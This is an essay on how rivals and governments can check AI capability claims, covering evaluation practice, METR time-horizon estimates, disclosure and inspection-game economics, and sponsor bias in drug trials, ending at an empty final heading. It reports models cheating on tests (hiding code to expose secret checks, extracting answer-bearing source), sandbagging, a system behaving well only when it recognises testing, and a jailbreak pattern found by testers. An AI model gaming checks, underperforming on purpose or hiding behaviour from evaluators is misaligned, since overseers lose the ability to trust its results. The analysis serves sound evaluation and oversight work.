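# How to Verify AI Capability Claims Made by Rival Developers and Governments

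## What a capability claim says and why a rival may doubt it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, or cannot, do a kind of task under stated conditions. Developers publish such claims when they release a model, often as scores on tests they ran themselves. Governments also make them, about systems built at home and abroad. Customers, investors and regulators act on these claims, and so do rivals, such as a company deciding how fast to move or a government wondering whether it has fallen behind. Verifying a claim for a rival means supplying evidence that holds up even if the rival doesn't trust whoever made the claim.

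Some claims are much easier to check than others. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), distinguishes a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which nobody can. Developers often make broad claims based on narrow tests. One of the brief's examples is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that developers cite as proof of "reasoning". A high score on GPQA shows that a model can answer hard science questions, but any broader claim needs a separate argument.

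### What an evaluation consists of

Suppose a developer says that its model can repair faulty computer programs. A tester collects 200 small programs, each with a known fault, and writes automatic checks that a repaired program must pass. The fixed set of tasks and the scoring rule together are called a benchmark. A language model by itself only produces text, so the tester also needs software, called a harness, that shows the model the files, lets it run commands, records what it has tried and allows another attempt after an error. The tester then tries to get the best performance the system can give by rewording the instructions, adding tools and allowing more time. This is called elicitation. The evaluation is the whole procedure, from choosing the tasks to writing the report. Suppose the model repairs 140 of the 200 programs.

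That figure could be too high. If the tester took the programs from a public website, the model may have seen the corrected versions during training, or may find them online during the test. This is called contamination, and the usual defence is a held-out test, whose tasks the tester keeps from developers. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the tester tunes the setup on the same tasks later used for scoring. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for measuring, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains.

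The figure could also be too low. In the same early account, UK AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a system as a determined user might. Testers also lack settled conventions. Early in 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

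### Three kinds of claim

A score of 140 out of 200 can support quite different conclusions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), a guide for outside testers, sorts them into conclusions about what a system can do at its best, which of two systems is better under equal conditions, and whether a system's safeguards hold.

To show what a system can do at its best, the evaluator needs the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably put together. The report should describe the harness and tools, the elicitation, the budget of time, attempts and money, and the reasons for thinking this setup is a fair proxy for the claimed ability. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task. A claim that it cannot is harder to support, because a different harness or a larger budget might have changed the score. Where performance is still rising at the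 largest budget an evaluator can manage, OpenAI recommends calling the result a lower bound.

A fair comparison keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both systems, and uses either one harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. In January 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models for several developers, changed its task suite and testing software and measured older models again. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). Anyone who compared an old figure with a new one would have mistaken the effect of the new test for a difference between models. Even with equal treatment, a standard harness may lack a feature that one of the systems depends on, and the test then understates what that system can do.

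Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks a developer puts around a model to prevent misuse. To support a claim that they hold, testers need to attack them as strongly as the relevant adversary could within a stated budget, and report which safeguards were switched on. If testers try only simple prompts and fail, they can claim only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found one attack pattern that drew out forbidden material across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI supplied, and built a custom harness that reused the pattern from one turn to the next.

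OpenAI has an interest in how its models are tested. It asks outside testers to run them at least once in Codex, its own coding harness. This may be the fairest way to find out what an OpenAI model can do, but some other harness would surely make the model look less capable. A competitor can reject that choice of harness and still use the list of things to report.

### Four questions a rival can ask

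Whichever kind of claim is at issue, a sceptical reader needs answers to the same four questions:

1. Was the tested model the one claimed?
2. Did the test measure the ability?
3. Did the report include all the results?
4. Did the system show all it could do?

Outside testers often depend on the developer to tell them which model they are testing, because they can reach an unreleased model only through an API, a connection over which they send requests and receive answers, and never see its trained parameters. Developers also produce several versions before a release. For example, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, but the observations in it dated from September 23, and METR elsewhere refers to the snapshot it tested as "Model 3 Early".

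Whether the test measured the ability depends on the tasks and the wording of the claim. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results on abilities relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not find one of the designs useful. Someone could make the claim that a model "can do AI research" look true or false by choosing different tasks from that collection.

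Results can be missing for innocent reasons. In May 2026, METR's public record of its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR cites limited capacity and warns readers not to treat the record as complete. A developer could also remove findings if it can edit the text. METR wrote the first draft of the Mythos 5.2 summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic then had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed a finding, but a rival cannot confirm this from the summary.

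A test may understate a system's real ability because the tester's elicitation was weak, the model refused some tasks, or the model or its developer deliberately lowered its performance, which is called sandbagging. When METR (2025) tested GPT-5, it relied partly on OpenAI to judge whether the results were misleading, using the company's answers to an "assurance checklist" along with a review of the model's reasoning.

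Readers who suspect exaggeration will mostly question which model was tested, how good the test was and which results are missing. Those who suspect concealment have a harder job because they are looking for a performance that nobody has seen.

### Why a claim may run too high or too low

Developers have commercial reasons to overstate, because buyers and funders compare scores. Stanford HAI warns that claims based on benchmarks increasingly influence investment, regulation and the use of models in critical systems, and it acknowledges that developers may overstate unintentionally. Timing can also make a rival more suspicious. In November 2026, Newsroom America reports, METR released a heavily redacted study which found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. The timing is not evidence that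 anyone inflated METR's estimate, but a competitor who cannot read the redacted parts will notice that Anthropic stood to gain from it.

Governments have their own reasons to exaggerate their AI capabilities. A government may want the prestige of leading in a prominent technology, or may hope that an adversary who believes in its AI-assisted weapons or cyber operations will be more cautious. This kind of deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so a convincing exaggeration works as well as a real capability.

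The reasons to understate capabilities have grown along with safety rules. Before 2025, UK AISI was already working on capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that should trigger protective measures once found in testing. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold avoids any duties that come with reaching it. A company that is ahead may also understate its capabilities so that competitors don't learn what is possible, and a government may do so to keep an adversary from hurrying to catch up.

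A developer can have reasons both to overstate and to understate the same result. Skill at AI research appeals to investors but worries regulators, and the same company addresses both. A rival therefore cannot correct for bias by discounting every claim by a fixed percentage, because the direction of the bias depends on the ability and the audience. The rival's doubts also deserve some suspicion, since a competitor gains from belittling a good result.

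### One model, several estimates

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how far a result can move on the single question of whether the test measured the ability. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$:

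$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ differ from model to model. The chance is one half where $a = b\log t$, so the 50% time horizon is $e^{a/b}$. A model with a six-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person six hours. This does not mean the model can work alone for six hours, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

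Before publishing, METR checks whether the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Automatic searches and staff flag suspicious runs, several human reviewers examine them, and METR normally counts confirmed cheating as failure. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's raw successes gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but human review found that the model had cheated in some of them, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A seller could therefore more than double the reported result by publishing the 13-hour figure without mentioning the review, even though that figure is a real measurement.

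In June 2026, the gap between estimates became too wide to reconcile for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret checks, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the horizon at around 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40, and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval stretches from 13 to 11,400 because no data remain for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

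The choice also changes which model ranks ahead. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be ahead of both. Customers want to know whether a model can do the work as set, and a model that breaks the rules has not shown that it can. But a model that cheated might also have been able to succeed honestly, so someone worried about hidden ability might reasonably treat 11.3 hours as too low.

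The largest figures were in any case too high for the test to measure reliably. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it then used, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Data at the top of the range had been thin before. The essay *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were competing. With so few tasks, the whole curve can shift if reviewers score a handful of runs differently. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks.

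Even without cheating, hours are a rough unit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate barely changed, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, about the size of the correction to GPT-5.4. An error in the human times moves every model's horizon in the same direction and mostly preserves the ranking, whereas cheating raises only the horizon of the model that cheats. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that equal ratios of time are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a doubled horizon does not mean a fixed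 gain in ability.

METR still had to reach a judgment on GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from scores OpenAI had shared on other benchmarks, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public material. METR (2026) also depended on the developer's figures when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 that September. It ran a few tests over ten business days of access, but relied primarily on earlier trends and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee.

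## What theory predicts about reports from interested parties

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. Economists have long studied how much an audience can learn from a better-informed party that stands to gain from what the audience believes. In their models, this depends mostly on whether the audience can check the report and whether it can tell when information has been left out.

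### Reports that nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on a guess about it. In every equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides want similar things. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

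Suppose a developer knows its model's ability on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants a rival's estimate to be 10 points too high. Its reports can then credibly distinguish at most two ranges. "Low" covers abilities from 0 to 30, so the rival guesses 15, and "high" covers the rest, so the rival guesses 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like the rival to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one report to the other. With a finer scale, the developer would exaggerate and the rival would stop believing its reports. If the developer wanted the estimate to be only 1 point too high, its reports could distinguish seven ranges, but if it wanted 25 points or more, the rival would learn nothing from them.

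Direct competitors are probably close to that last case on most questions, though they may share an interest in avoiding an accident. Penalties for lying can also make reports more informative. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that most theory assumes people can either lie without penalty or not lie at all. He studies the case in between, where lying is possible but penalized. Reports in that case can carry more information than cheap talk, where lying has no penalty.

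### Evidence that the sender can show or withhold

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who cannot lie but can withhold information. His example is a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and buyers can count them after the sale at no cost. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Every seller with something to disclose therefore discloses all of it. This holds even if the seller has no competitors and expects no repeat business.

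Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. By this reasoning, a developer that leaves a standard benchmark out of its release notes should expect readers to assume a poor score.

The claim has to be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which buyers can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's claim of "strong reasoning" is similarly vague, whereas a pass rate on named tasks can be checked. Where quality is too costly to describe or verify, Grossman suggests that a warranty can inform buyers instead. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see that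 it has broken down, and buyers will suspect poor quality if the seller offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly promise refunds when its system fails at an advertised task, and a competitor could learn something from how generous the promise was.

What counts as bad news depends on what the sender wants. If a developer hopes to stay below a safety threshold, readers should take its silence as a sign that its model is strong. But the same developer may also want investors to think the model is strong. When it has both motives, readers cannot tell whether silence means the model is strong or weak, so the developer is under less pressure to disclose.

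Readers also need to know that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Economists associate his paper with the explanation that investors cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds a bad one can pass for a manager who has none.

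To see how much this uncertainty lets developers hide, suppose 75% of them have run a certain test and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers can prove a score but cannot prove that they never ran the test. In equilibrium, those with scores below 33.3 stay silent. They make up a quarter of all developers and have an average score of 16.7. Another quarter are silent because they never ran the test, and their average ability is 50. Readers who cannot separate the two groups estimate 33.3 for any silent developer, so a developer with a lower score gains nothing by disclosing it. If 99% had run the test, only those scoring below about 9 would hide their scores. A public record that a test took place would therefore be useful even without the result. The blanks in METR's own record in 2026 are not evidence of a withheld result, because METR may not have had time to test those models.

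### Certifiers paid by the seller

An outside certifier could supply the missing evidence, but it has its own interests. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. It can still capture a large share of the value created by trade.

To see why, suppose products are worth between 0 and 100 dollars to buyers, spread evenly, and buyers treat any product without a certificate as worthless. If the certifier sets a standard that every product meets, buyers will pay the average value, 50 dollars, for a certified product. The certifier can then charge just under 50 dollars, and every seller will buy a certificate, leaving the certifier with nearly all the sales revenue. If it published exact values instead, a seller would pay only if its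 product was worth more than the fee. The best fee would still be 50 dollars, but only half the sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of 25 dollars per seller.

In this example, buyers learn almost nothing even though nobody lies or takes a bribe. Experiments can address the separate question of whether payment leads real auditors to shade their findings. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. A regulator with a single threshold may need only a pass-or-fail result, but a competitor trying to judge the size of a lead needs the score.

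Letting the buyer pay instead has its own drawbacks. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that buyers can infer from a missing certificate that the seller had something to hide, but only if the seller would have been the one to order it. They also find that a certifier paid by buyers has an incentive to obstruct transparency in the market, since uncertain buyers are its customers.

### The best of many results

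A developer can also mislead by choosing among accurate results, for example by privately testing many variants on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best. Suppose it has $n$ equally good variants with true score $\mu$. Each measured score is $\mu$ plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve whose typical size is the standard error $\sigma$. The best score falls below $\mu + z\sigma$ only if all $n$ scores do. The chance of that is $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance for a single score. Averaging over this distribution gives

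$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For the test of 200 faulty programs, a model that truly repairs 70% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200}$, or 3.2 percentage points. The table gives the expected excess of the best score over the truth.

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess on the 200-program test |
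|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 points |

With 20 variants, the developer can expect to report about 152 repaired programs instead of 140, even though no variant is better than the others. Bidders at an auction face the same problem, called the winner's curse. The winner is likely to be someone who overestimated the prize's value, and Milgrom notes that bidders can protect themselves by lowering their bids.

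If the developer announces in advance that it will test 20 variants, a reader can subtract 1.87 standard errors from the best score and be right on average. The reader can also set a higher threshold for accepting a result. A single score exceeds the truth by more than 1.64 standard errors only 5% of the time, but at least one of 20 does so 64% of the time. Keeping the chance of being misled at 5% requires a threshold of 2.80 standard errors. If the developer gives the number of variants only afterwards, it can leave failed ones out of the count. Milgrom has a related result about a buyer who can take in only $k$ of a salesman's $N$ pieces of data. The salesman shows the $k$ best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This also requires the buyer to know $N$.

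Subtracting the full 1.87 standard errors can overcorrect. If every variant faces the same tasks, they share part of the error, and picking the best score does not select for that part. When half the error variance is shared, the excess falls to 1.32 standard errors. The variants may also differ in real ability, so the best score may partly reflect a better model. A simpler remedy is to test the chosen variant once more on fresh tasks and publish that score whatever it is.

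### When inspection deters misreporting

An inspector can deter false reports without checking all of them. Misreporting does not pay if

$$\text{chance of audit} \times \text{chance of detection} \times \text{penalty} > \text{gain}$$

Suppose an inflated score would earn a developer $10 million and the penalty for being caught is $40 million. If the inspector audits half of all reports and an audit exposes 60% of false ones, the expected penalty for lying is $12 million, so the developer does better by reporting honestly. If the inspector audits only 40% of reports, the expected penalty falls to $9.6 million and lying becomes more profitable.

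Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives this condition for ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where passengers have no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, one check in 20 journeys would be enough to deter them. He also models arms-control treaties, where a state that inspectors catch loses its gain as well as paying the penalty. With the developer's figures, the overall chance of being caught would need to exceed 20% if the developer lost its gain, compared with 25% if it kept it. A company that has already raised money on an inflated score probably keeps much of what it gained, so the fare dodger is a better comparison than the treaty violator.

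Deterrence also depends on how quickly inspectors detect a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, study violations whose gain grows until inspectors find them. Inspection deters if the expected time to detection is shorter than the penalty divided by the gain per unit of time. If the inflated score brings in 10 million dollars a month and the penalty is still 40 million, inspectors need to expose it within four months on average. Inspectors can only estimate gains and penalties roughly, but Avenhaus and Krieger show that, in many of their games, the inspection schedule that is best against a determined cheater also deters whenever deterrence is possible, so inspectors can choose it without exact figures.

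Detection may be the hardest part for AI. If a test uncovers concealed ability only one time in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter concealment, even when the inspector audits every report. The tested party may also notice the inspection. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors, whereas in Avenhaus's equilibrium fines would cover the full cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

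An AI system might recognise a test in a similar way. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned system and then decides whether to deploy another. Suppose the evaluator deploys the second copy only if the first behaves well, and the system gains 1 if the deployed copy misbehaves and 0 otherwise. A system that can tell the test from real use behaves well in the test, misbehaves once deployed and always gains 1. A system that cannot tell them apart must misbehave with the same probability $x$ in both, so its expected gain is $x(1-x)$, which is at most one quarter.

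### Claims of ability and claims of inability

A demonstration can settle the claim "Our system can do X." If the sceptic chooses fresh tasks, rules out human help and confirms which system is running, one success is enough to show that the system can do the task. More runs are needed only to learn how often it succeeds.

No run of failures can prove "our system cannot do X" in the same way. If a system fails 100 independent attempts, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a user who tried another 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The system might also succeed at once with a better harness or a larger budget.

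The claim "We have no stronger system" is even harder to verify, because testing the system on show reveals nothing about others the developer may have. Milgrom's argument for full disclosure has the same problem. He acknowledges that it requires the buyer to be able to verify statements like "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of the assumption that claims can be verified. In Grossman's example, a seller can prove that a box holds at least six apples by taking out six, but to prove that it holds at most six, the seller must let the buyer empty it. Nobody knows how to check a capable AI system that completely, let alone a whole company.

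An honest developer with a weak model cannot use a demonstration to prove that it isn't hiding a stronger one, and its rival should read its silence as possible concealment. To be believed, it has to open itself to inspection and accept penalties large enough to make concealment not worth the risk. A developer with a strong model can prove its strength whenever it likes, but it may prefer not to, because competitors would also learn what is possible. Grossman assumes that disclosure has no downside for the seller, so his argument does not cover a seller who stays silent to protect a secret.

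### Honest error and disagreement over what to measure

Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, but developers often do not know the limits of their own systems. Some gaps between claim and result will be honest mistakes, and others will arise by chance, so someone who treats every gap as deceit will punish honest developers. The simple inspection condition ignores this problem. When Avenhaus adds false alarms to his treaty model, he finds that the condition is no longer enough to keep parties honest. If everyone is honest, checks produce only false alarms, so the inspector would rather stop checking, which makes cheating worthwhile again. He restores honesty by having the inspector commit publicly to always checking and to a stated rate of false alarms.

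None of these models deals with a dispute about what to measure. Sobel and Crawford give the sender a single number to report, and Milgrom's buyer and salesman agree on which results are better news. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol don't fit either description, because they depended heavily on whether cheating counted as failure. OpenAI and a rival could agree on every run in METR's data and still disagree about what the model can do. Neither a larger fine nor fuller disclosure would settle that disagreement, because they would have to agree on the scoring rule before the test.

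## Drug trials paid for by the maker compared with independent trials

Drug companies have tested their own products for decades, and governments, universities and competing companies have often tested the same products. Trials of a given type of drug mostly use the same few rating scales, so a gap between the results of two trials is easier to interpret than a gap between two AI evaluations with different scoring rules.

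In a randomised trial, chance decides whether a patient receives the drug or a comparator, which may be another drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). If the trial is double-blind, neither the patients nor the doctors know who received which. These precautions protect the comparison within a trial, but they don't make it safe to compare company trials with independent ones, because companies may choose to test better drugs or to use weaker comparators. Either choice would produce favourable results even if the trial was run and reported without sponsor bias, the tendency of a study to favour whoever paid for it.

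### The same two drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

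The method takes a drug's lead over its comparator in sponsored trials and subtracts its lead in the other trials. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% on placebo. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%. The estimated effect of sponsorship is

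$$(47 - 31) - (25 - 23) = 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

Oostrom applied a regression based on the same idea to 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug's lead was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker sponsored the trial, a difference equal to 49% of the average lead of 0.35. A sponsored drug was 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage and 28 points more likely to come first in its trial.

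Timing explains some of this. Companies run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug that won approval through lucky results will probably do worse in later trials, whoever pays for them. When Oostrom allowed for the time since approval, the effect fell to 0.14. It fell to 0.10 when larger trials counted for more. The antipsychotic trials alone showed a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

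The comparison most relevant to rivals is between trials sponsored by different companies. In those trials, the effect of sponsorship was 0.25 standard deviations, against 0.16 when the comparison included trials with no company sponsor. Oostrom attributes the difference to competing companies having opposite interests, whereas an independent researcher has no stake in either drug. Both estimates are imprecise, though, and the difference may be due to chance.

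### Trials that pass the usual quality checks

The pattern extends well beyond psychiatry. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers about drug and device studies for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than independent ones to report favourable results, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

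Lundh and colleagues also compared the trials on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of them. The only difference they found was that industry-sponsored studies more often reported satisfactory blinding. A competitor who checked a sponsored trial for the usual faults would probably find it at least as sound as an independent one, so the bias must come from something those checks don't cover.

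### Results that stay in the drawer

Of the ways sponsorship could bias published results, non-publication has the best evidence. In Oostrom's data, a trial was more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while results for drugs without a sponsor in the trial made little difference.

Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding each of them once reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more were probably missing. Only 23% of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data, which suggests about four trials for every one observed. Counting each known unpublished trial four times reduces the effect by about 50%. If three trials are missing for every one in the data, and all the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%. The two estimates differ because they rest on different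 assumptions about the missing trials, and each has a large margin of error.

The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, after leading journals had begun requiring trials to be registered before they enrolled patients. Other transparency rules and practices changed in the same years, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

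Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, looked for missing results more directly. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify its methods in advance and hand over the results. Turner and colleagues searched the journals for each of the 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA files they obtained.

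| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals reported positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so publication inflated it by 32%. Turner and colleagues found that all 12 drugs still beat placebo when every trial was counted.

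This evidence is unusually strong because it compares two accounts of the same trials, so differences between drugs or patients cannot explain the gap. However, Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. Companies also sponsored all 74 trials, so the study cannot compare their publication record with that of independent trials. Oostrom's finding that results affect publication mainly for sponsored drugs helps provide that comparison.

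The problem has since become smaller. A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), found that journals overstated the benefit of four newer antidepressants by 0.05 standard deviations, half the figure for the older drugs. But journals published only 7 of the 15 negative trials in a form that agreed with the FDA. A similar comparison for anxiety disorders, reported by The Pharmaceutical Journal, found that the benefit was overstated by 15%.

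### A weak opponent or a convenient measure

A company can also bias a trial before it begins. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. They then asked two physicians, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them.

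The rating scale had no midpoint, so an abstract that called the drugs about equal but mentioned minor advantages for the sponsor's drug still counted in favour of that drug. The physicians were also judging summaries, which authors can slant. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled the measured symptom scores from 78 studies. Those scores put olanzapine ahead of risperidone and risperidone ahead of quetiapine, and the circle in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper disappeared.

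Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible sources of bias. Several trials by risperidone's competitors allowed up to 12 milligrams of the drug a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 milligrams added side effects but no benefit. Others capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20. Some trials may have enrolled patients for whom the older comparator had already failed. Heres and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the choices changed any result, and they considered most of the choices subtle. They suggest that a company planning a trial could ask its competitor to recommend the dose for the competitor's own drug. Similarly, an AI company could ask a rival to specify the harness for the rival's model.

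Oostrom's data support the part of this account about comparators better than the part about doses. Companies do choose weaker comparators, and the 49% estimate excludes any advantage from that choice because it holds the pair of drugs fixed. But doses were similar in sponsored and other trials of the same pair, and the effect barely changed when Oostrom compared arms with the same dose. All the recorded features of trials and patients together explained about 4% of the effect, although the confidence interval reaches 45%. These features do not capture everything a sponsor can arrange, such as how closely staff monitor patients.

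*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* also suggests that the choice of comparator helps explain the gap between industry-funded and other trials. The main result was positive in 85% of trials with industry funding and 67% of those without. This gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers separated trials against an active treatment from those against placebo or no treatment. Positive results were still more common in industry-funded trials in both groups, and only 37 trials lacked industry funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

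Sponsors can also make a drug look better by choosing which outcomes to emphasize. In the 11 antidepressant trials that journals presented as positive although the FDA had judged otherwise, the outcome chosen in advance had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the papers omitted that outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one. This evidence is as direct as the evidence on missing trials, though it covers far fewer cases.

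A sponsor can also choose in advance an outcome measure that favours its drug. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) analysed a separate set of 509 trials from three leading journals using odds ratios, which divide the odds of a good outcome with the new treatment by the odds without it. For drug trials that measured surrogate outcomes, such as laboratory values or scans, the ratio was 4.10 with company funding and 1.66 with nonprofit funding. The paper reported no difference for outcomes that patients experience directly, such as survival or relief from symptoms, but the ratio was still higher with company funding (1.55 against 1.29), and the confidence intervals barely touch. The surrogate comparison includes only 11 nonprofit trials. The trials also tested different drugs for different diseases, so the companies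 may have had better drugs.

### Conclusions that outrun the results

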